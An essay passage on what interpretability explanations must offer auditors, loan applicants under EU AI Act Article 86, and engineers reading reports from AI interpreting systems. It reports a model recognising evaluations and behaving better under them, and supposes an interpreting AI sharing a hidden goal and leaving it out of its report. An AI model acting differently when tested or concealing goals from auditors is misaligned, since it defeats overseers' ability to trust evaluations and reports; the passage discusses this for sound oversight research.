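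Convincing an outside auditor takes both an explanation and a grasp of what depends on what. The developer has to state a claim specific enough to test, and the auditor has to grasp enough to choose tests the developer didn't suggest. She can't rely on the model's behaviour alone, because it may behave differently when it is being tested. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it was good at recognising them. When researchers suppressed the activations associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

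An auditor may also need more complete information than an engineer does. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help us muddle through, as long as we use other methods as well. Taken literally, that means missing about 19% of the concepts at any moment (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). An engineer looking for the cause of one fault can do a lot with the other 81%, but an auditor who has to certify that a model has no hidden goal also needs some reason to think that no such goal is in the part she missed.

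A person affected by a decision needs reasons she can follow and use. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, from the organisation that made it. The right covers decisions based on the output of AI systems in most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and hiring. The decision must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must think it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right has exceptions, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

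Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from August 2, 2026. In "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026), the National Law Review reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system. The earlier date applies to uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but uses the same high-risk classification, so it is unclear how much anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

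Suppose a bank scores loan applicants by taking their income in thousands of euros and subtracting 2 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone who scores at least 30. An applicant who earns €34,000 and has missed three payments scores 34 − 6 = 28. She can't do anything with "You didn't meet our criteria", but if the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, or with €2,000 more income, she learns what the decision depended on and can check whether the bank has counted her payments correctly.

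The clerk who writes this letter needn't grasp how the system works. Even if the bank used a large neural network, nobody there would need to know what its units did, since they could run it again on altered applications and report which alterations changed the decision. They would have to check that the alterations were realistic and that no member of staff had overruled the network. So this purpose always requires articulation, but only the applicant has to grasp much, and she needs to grasp the decision rather than the network.

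### When an AI system does the interpreting

Language models already write labels for neurons and answer questions about activations. Suppose an AI system goes further and runs thousands of patching experiments on a model, and a safety engineer reads in its report that the model's refusals depend mainly on three features. If the report is right and she has good reason to believe it, she knows something about why the model refuses requests, but she doesn't yet know what would happen if two of the features changed at once.

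Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that if a model makes predictions without explaining them, we can only believe it for outside reasons, such as its track record. They want interpretability researchers to judge a model's claims by the content of its explanations instead. But if the engineer believes the report because the interpreting system has usually been right, she is still relying on a track record, though it is the interpreting system's rather than the model's.

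The interpreting system might understand the model even if the researcher doesn't. We could test this as we would test a person, by asking it to predict the results of new kinds of patches before it runs them. If its predictions were accurate, it would have grasped some of what goes on in the model, though perhaps no human would have.

People often depend on one another's understanding. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner, but for each part there is an engineer who does, and we can ask her questions. The safety engineer can also question the interpreting system, so she may not be much worse off if she only wants to repair a fault and can test the repair herself. An auditor is in a harder position, because an interpreting system trained similarly to the model it studies might miss the same problems, or have the same hidden goal and leave it out of the report. The auditor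 would need to choose some of the patches herself and check the results without the system's help.

Other AI systems could help to test the reports. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains computer programs to use explanations in place of people, and compares their results with those of people, including Hase and Bansal's students. This method takes few resources and can show whether an explanation contains enough information for a task. But a program might succeed with an explanation that no person could use, so the method can't show whether the engineer has understood what she read.

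To find that out, the interpreting system could leave 20 patches out of its report and ask her whether each one would change the model's answer. If half of them did, she would have about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right by guessing. She could then study her mistakes and try again with new patches, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves. This would take longer than reading the report and wouldn't be worth the time for many repairs.
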